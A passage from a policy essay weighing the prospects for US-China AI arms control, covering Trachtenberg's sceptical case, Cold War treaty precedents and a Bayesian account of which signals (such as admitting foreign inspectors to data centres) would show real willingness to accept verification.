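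Leicht is right that a coalition without the United States and China can't restrain frontier development by agreement alone. Its members would have to use their leverage, and for the Netherlands or South Korea that would mean confronting the United States, which protects them. They can do more to prepare for a crisis. Leicht recommends short, narrow proposals that leaders could take up during one, and smaller countries can write those without permission.

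He also points to a slower route to agreement. The naval race of the early 1920s ended when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. AI is expensive too. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. But private investors fund most of this spending, so the American government has less financial reason to seek limits than Britain had in 1922.

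### Are the rivals' aims too opposed?

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025), which is about nuclear weapons, argues that no change of circumstances will help while China and Russia want to overturn the existing world order. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, says the United States seeks stability to preserve the status quo, while its rivals see that stability as the problem. He cites the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when countries need it least. The hostility that gives enemies a reason to limit their weapons also keeps them from agreeing, whereas Britain and America could easily agree but have no reason to.

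Trachtenberg's main evidence is Soviet behaviour. American officials hoped the 1972 treaty on missile defences would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build more large missiles, but its biggest build-up came afterwards. He also cites repeated Soviet and Russian cheating. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the same institute, extend the argument to AI. They add that Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles were well known but the other powers lacked the will to respond, which better verification would not have fixed.

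The best reply to Gray's paradox is the record of agreements between enemies. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that the Cold War superpowers cooperated against accidental nuclear war, the spread of nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* adds the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which came out of an intense contest for prestige. Despite their different worldviews, these governments shared a wish to avoid certain outcomes, which the paradox does not account for.

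Sceptics can answer that many of those agreements required little, and that the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. The 1987 missile treaty is harder for them to dismiss, because it shows that a treaty can be worth having even if it eventually fails. Trachtenberg blames its collapse on Russian violations, but by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it.

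The sceptics' argument is also hard to test. Trachtenberg treats China's reluctance to limit its nuclear weapons as a sign of hostile aims, while Dodge and Hochberg explain its interest in AI rules as a plan to cheat. If both refusal and acceptance count as bad faith, we can't infer China's intentions from its answer. A better test would be whether China accepted checks that made cheating difficult.

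Trachtenberg favours talking to rivals, as long as nobody expects the talks to produce limits. The United States and China agreed to something close to that in September.

### What would show that preferences had changed?

Statements are weak evidence that a government has become willing to accept inspection, because it can make them without giving anything up. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a government has become willing. A willing government would call for AI safety 90 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one 60 per cent. Hearing such a call should raise the observer's estimate only to 27 per cent. Suppose also that a willing government would admit foreign inspectors to one data centre 30 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one 2 per cent. Seeing inspectors admitted should raise the estimate from 20 to 79 per cent.

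By this standard, several events would be informative:

- Either government uses the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident that the other had not noticed.
- The United States offers to restrict its own laboratories in return for Chinese restrictions, while it still believes it is ahead.
- China invites foreign experts to test monitoring equipment at a Chinese data centre.
- An American president asks Congress to approve an AI agreement, which would make it harder for a successor to drop.
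- Both countries sign a Manchester Compact that still contains independent checks and says who will carry them out.

The timing of an agreement would help show what caused it. If it followed a disaster and used existing monitoring methods, fear would be the most likely explanation. If it came soon after engineers proved that a verification device could work without revealing secrets, the obstacle was probably technical. The next opportunity is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that tariffs are the main unfinished business.
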